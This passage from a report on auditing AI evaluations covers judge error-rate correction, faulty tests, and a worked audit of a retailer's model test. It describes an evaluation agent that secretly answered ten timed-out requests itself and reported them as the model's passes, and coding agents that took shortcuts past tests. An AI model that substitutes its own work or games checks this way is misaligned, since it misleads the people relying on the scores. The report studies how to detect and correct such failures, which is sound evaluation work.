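A judge's error rates measured on one model may be wrong for another. Fiedler also tried correcting the scores from the biology comparison in which a judge had wrongly put Gemma behind Qwen. Using the same error rates for both models put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points. Measuring the rates separately for each model gave a gap of about zero, but the range extended from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

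The judge's verdicts on Gemma were only slightly better than chance, so the factor (1 − *f* − *g*) was just 0.09, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error. A method called PPI++, which starts with the average from human-graded replies and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust it, did better. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends reporting the factor separately for each model and making weaker claims when the factor is low or differs between models.

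If an evaluator passes everything, no correction is possible, because *f* is 1 and *g* is 0 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This happened in *Catching One in Five*, where the system flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

### How well preventive measures work

Replacing judges with programs is the control with the strongest evidence. A program that compares two numbers can't solve the problem or fill in a missing step, and the rule-based checker described in the first section passed no wrong answers.

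But grading programs sometimes reject valid answers. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that 9 of 154 LiveCodeBench programming problems had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the task. In one problem, any pair of numbers that met certain conditions was a correct answer. One input had a huge number of valid pairs, but the test accepted only the pair 20250126 and 1.

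Submission rules can cause even more false fails. *Harness as a Language* (2026) ran agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which some tasks require an action and no written answer. In 14.9% of tasks, the agent did everything else correctly but failed because it submitted a report. The prompt hadn't explained the rule clearly, and when it did, only 1 of 1,251 agents made this mistake.

Programs also aren't always better at detecting cheating. Gabor and colleagues compared two ways to catch coding agents that took shortcuts: a judge and hidden tests. On the sound problems, the hidden tests flagged four honest attempts, each of which had failed a single test, and missed three shortcuts by Claude Code. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, though people checked only the solutions that at least one method had flagged and a few others.

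Human-graded samples have the next best evidence. They reveal false passes that every automatic stage has missed, like the 23 defects in the food-ordering system, but they don't prevent substitution. Their main drawback is the time people spend grading, and people also make mistakes. In Ma and colleagues' study of competition proofs, experts who graded the same proof came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. In another batch of the food-ordering conversations, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a second, sceptical check confirmed 85 of them.

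Instructions to the evaluator are easy to add, but their results vary widely. Sethi and colleagues had great success making a model report whether a retrieval had worked, but telling GPT-4o to grade only by the answer key helped much less. An instruction may work better if it asks for something the tester can see, such as a status line, than if it forbids something that happens out of sight. Two experiments with different models and tasks can't establish that, but a tester can easily compare both kinds of instruction on planted errors.

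The evidence for using separate models at separate stages is only indirect. Yuan and colleagues found that models have an advantage on tests when they wrote the answer key, so a model other than the one being tested should write it. But a second model can fill in a missing step as easily as the first, and models from different companies can share the same mistake. Using a second model also adds cost and another set of error rates to measure.

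No published study seems to have tested whether making a judge quote the passage that earns each point reduces undeserved credit. Requiring quotes is still a sensible precaution, but a program can't check that the quoted words justify the point, and a strict rule would fail good answers that leave a routine step unstated.

### A complete audit of a small evaluation

Suppose the retailer tests its small model on 200 written return requests. An agent sends the requests and collects the replies, and a judge compares each reply with an answer key that a program calculated from the order dates. The agent reports 118 passes, a score of 0.59.

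The retailer first secretly replaces the small model with a dummy that returns empty replies, and runs 50 requests. The results file should show all 50 replies as missing, but it contains 11 full replies that the agent wrote. The retailer therefore checks the original run against the call log and finds that ten calls had timed out. The agent had answered those requests itself, and all ten replies had passed.

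A short program, rather than the agent, now collects the replies and records a missing reply as a fail. With the dummy connected again, none of the 200 requests passes. The program then sends the ten requests to the small model, and four of the model's replies pass. The score is now 112 out of 200, or 0.56.

Staff next collect control replies for the judge, consisting of 200 failed replies by other small models and 100 correct replies. Half of the failed replies give the wrong decision, and the other half work out the dates correctly but stop before giving a decision. The judge passes 8 of the 100 wrong decisions and 52 of the 100 unfinished replies, and it fails 5 of the correct replies. So *f* is 0.30, *g* is 0.05, and the corrected score is 0.40.

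The judge seems to be supplying the missing decisions, but it could be reading them from the key. To check, staff reverse the key for the 52 unfinished replies that passed. Only 6 still pass, so the judge evidently works out the decision from the dates and credits it to the small model.

The estimate of *f* is right only if about half of the small model's own failures are unfinished replies. To check this, staff grade 100 random replies from the model. They find 41 correct and 59 wrong, and 30 of the wrong ones are unfinished. That is close enough to half, and the 41% correct agrees well with the corrected score.

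The retailer then adds a program that checks each reply before the judge sees it and fails any reply without a clear decision. None of the unfinished control replies passes now, which cuts *f* to 0.04. But the program also fails three correct replies, including one that reads only "send it back and we'll refund you", so *g* rises to 0.08.

| Stage of the audit | Passes out of 200 | Score |
|---|---|---|
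| As the agent reported it | 118 | 0.59 |
| With the agent's ten replies replaced | 112 | 0.56 |
| With unfinished replies failed automatically | 78 | 0.39 |
| After correction for the remaining errors | – | 0.40 |

As a last check, staff weaken the target by replacing the 41 replies they had graded as correct with wrong decisions. At the measured error rates, passes should fall by about 34, and they fall by 35, from 78 to 43.

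The retailer can report a score of 0.40 ± 0.08, along with the error rates and the ten replies it replaced. The range was ± 0.12 before the new program and narrowed because the remaining errors needed less correction.

Staff spent about two minutes on each reply, so checking 300 control replies and grading 100 real ones took over 13 hours. Grading all 200 real replies by hand would have taken half as long, so the audit makes sense only if the retailer will use the judge again. Staff can reuse the control replies for the next small model, but they should grade a fresh sample of that model's replies because it may fail in different ways.
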